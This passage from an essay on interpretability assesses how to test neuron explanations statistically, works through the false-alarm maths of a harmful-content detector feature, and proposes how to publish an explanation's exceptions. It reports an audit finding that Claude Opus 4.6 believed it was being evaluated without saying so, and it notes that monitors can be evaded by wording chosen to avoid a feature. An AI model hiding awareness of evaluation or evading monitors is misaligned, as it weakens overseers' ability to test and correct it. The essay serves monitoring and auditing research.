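The first concerns a test with no exceptions. If the true rate of exceptions is p, the chance of finding none in n independent tests is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest rate that is still compatible with a clean test at 95% confidence is the one for which this chance is 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

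For n = 300, p is 0.0099. A tester who finds no exceptions in 300 random inputs can therefore rule out an exception rate above about 1%, but not a lower one. The general margin that Yan and colleagues use would allow a rate of about 8%, because it doesn't use the fact that the count is zero. All 300 inputs must match the explanation in a test for false alarms, or activate the neuron in a test for misses.

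The second calculation concerns an alarm. Suppose that a million messages include 100 harmful ones, and that a feature described as "instructions for building weapons" fires on 95 of them. It also fires on 0.1% of the other 999,900 messages. Those figures sound excellent, but the feature raises 95 correct alarms and about 1,000 false ones, so only

95 / (95 + 1,000) ≈ 9%

of its alarms are right. Together, the calculations are sobering. A clean test on 300 harmless messages would allow a false-alarm rate of 1%, which means 10,000 false alarms in a million messages. For half of the alarms to be right, the rate must be below about 0.01%, and establishing that takes some 32,000 harmless messages without a single false alarm. Fortunately, harmless messages are plentiful, and a program can run the feature on all of them. Harmful ones are harder to collect. If the figure of 95 out of 100 came from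 a sample of that size, the true detection rate could be anywhere from about 89% to 98%.

Whether 9% is acceptable depends on what happens after an alarm. It is far too low for a system that closes accounts automatically. If alarms go to a reviewer instead, the reviewer reads about 1,100 messages out of a million to find 95 harmful ones, which is much less work than reading them all. Adding a second detector that keeps 95% of the correct alarms and 5% of the false ones would leave about 90 correct alarms and 50 false ones, so 64% would be correct. This assumes that the two detectors make unrelated mistakes, which is doubtful if both react to the same words. Later steps also can't recover the five harmful messages that the feature missed.

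A detector made from explained neurons should also be compared with simpler ones. Shone and Dunlap found that theirs generally detected harmful text better than keyword or similarity search, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Where labels exist, the argument for using neurons is that an auditor can read what each one responds to, but this argument weakens as the explanations become less accurate.

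### Do the exceptions contain the danger?

All of these calculations assume that future inputs resemble the tested ones. In AI Frontiers' *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025), Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott argue that safety depends on inputs unlike those tested. They write that much of a large model's complexity exists to handle cases in which no simple rule gives the right answer. A short explanation has to leave those cases out, but they are often where the risks arise, so an explanation can be accurate on nearly every input and still be useless for safety. Hendrycks and Hiscott compare a model's terabytes of weights with a paragraph of less than a kilobyte, and they quote Rehder's warning that explanation may be harmful "in domains where exceptions are common".

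The comparison of sizes is a weaker argument against explanations of neurons, because nobody proposes to describe a whole model in one paragraph. Transluce wrote two explanations for each of 458,752 neurons in a Llama model. At 100 characters each, they would total about 92 megabytes, for a model of roughly 16 gigabytes. The explanations would be less than a hundredth of the model's size, so they would leave out a lot, and no person could read them all. But the loss is far smaller than in the comparison between a terabyte and a kilobyte.

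An exception to one neuron's explanation also isn't necessarily an edge case for the whole model. If the "stop" neuron fails to fire on one "don't stop", other neurons may carry the same information, and the output may not change. But every neuron could also behave as described while an unusual combination of them made the model do something dangerous. The exception rates of individual explanations are therefore poor evidence about rare failures of the whole model.

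Incomplete explanations can still uncover problems, even rare ones. Shone and Dunlap report that neurons helped an auditor find behaviours hidden in fine-tuned models. Natural language autoencoders, which turn a layer's activations into text, describe a single moment of processing rather than a neuron's general behaviour, so an unusual case gets its own description. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used these autoencoders to audit Claude Opus 4.6 before its release and found cases in which the model believed it was being evaluated but didn't say so. They supported these findings with independent methods, which was necessary because the texts sometimes contain invented details.

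A neuron explanation can help find some hidden problems, but Hendrycks and Hiscott are still right on their main point, that it can't guarantee none remain. A person who wants to evade a monitor will look for wording that fails to activate the neuron, and an error rate measured on random messages doesn't limit what they can find. But the approach Hendrycks and Hiscott prefer, which labels and controls patterns of activity across many neurons, has the same difficulty. A direction labelled "honesty" can also have exceptions, and a tester would look for them in the same way.

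The large laboratories have moved some way towards this view of what explanations are good for. In December 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that it had turned from ambitious reverse-engineering to solving practical problems directly. A year later, *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) described a similar shift at Anthropic, towards research likely to help safety work within 18 months. One reason is that newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it down, so monitors that read only their text may catch less. Anthropic now runs monitors in production that are based on tools for translating activations into text, but the team doesn't consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

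### What to publish with an accepted explanation

An accepted explanation needs a record of its exceptions, so that other people can decide whether it is good enough for their own purpose. Suppose that new text reveals a few firings of the "stop" neuron that the best explanation doesn't cover. The entry might read:

The explanation is that the neuron fires on "stop" after "don't" or "won't". Firing means activation above zero on the token "stop", in English web text from a named collection. There were no false alarms in 300 new matching tokens and 6 misses in 300 new firings, so at 95% confidence the false alarm rate is below 1% and the miss rate is below 4%. Four of the misses follow "can't". The other two have no known pattern, and both passages are attached. All six activations are below the neuron's median. The explanation was revised twice, with 12 candidates considered, and the final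 test used documents that had not been used earlier. The neuron's effect on output was not tested. The explanation is accepted for searching a corpus, but not for editing the model or blocking messages.

The attached passages matter as much as the rates. A reader who builds a filter for customer complaints will care a great deal about "can't stop", which a 2% rate alone would not reveal. The history lets a reader judge how much of the result might be luck, since a good result is less likely to arise by chance among 12 candidates than among 1,200.

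The obvious next step would be to add "can't" to the phrase. That change is based on only four examples, so the new version needs to be tested on a fresh sample that includes other uses of "can't stop", some of which may not activate the neuron.
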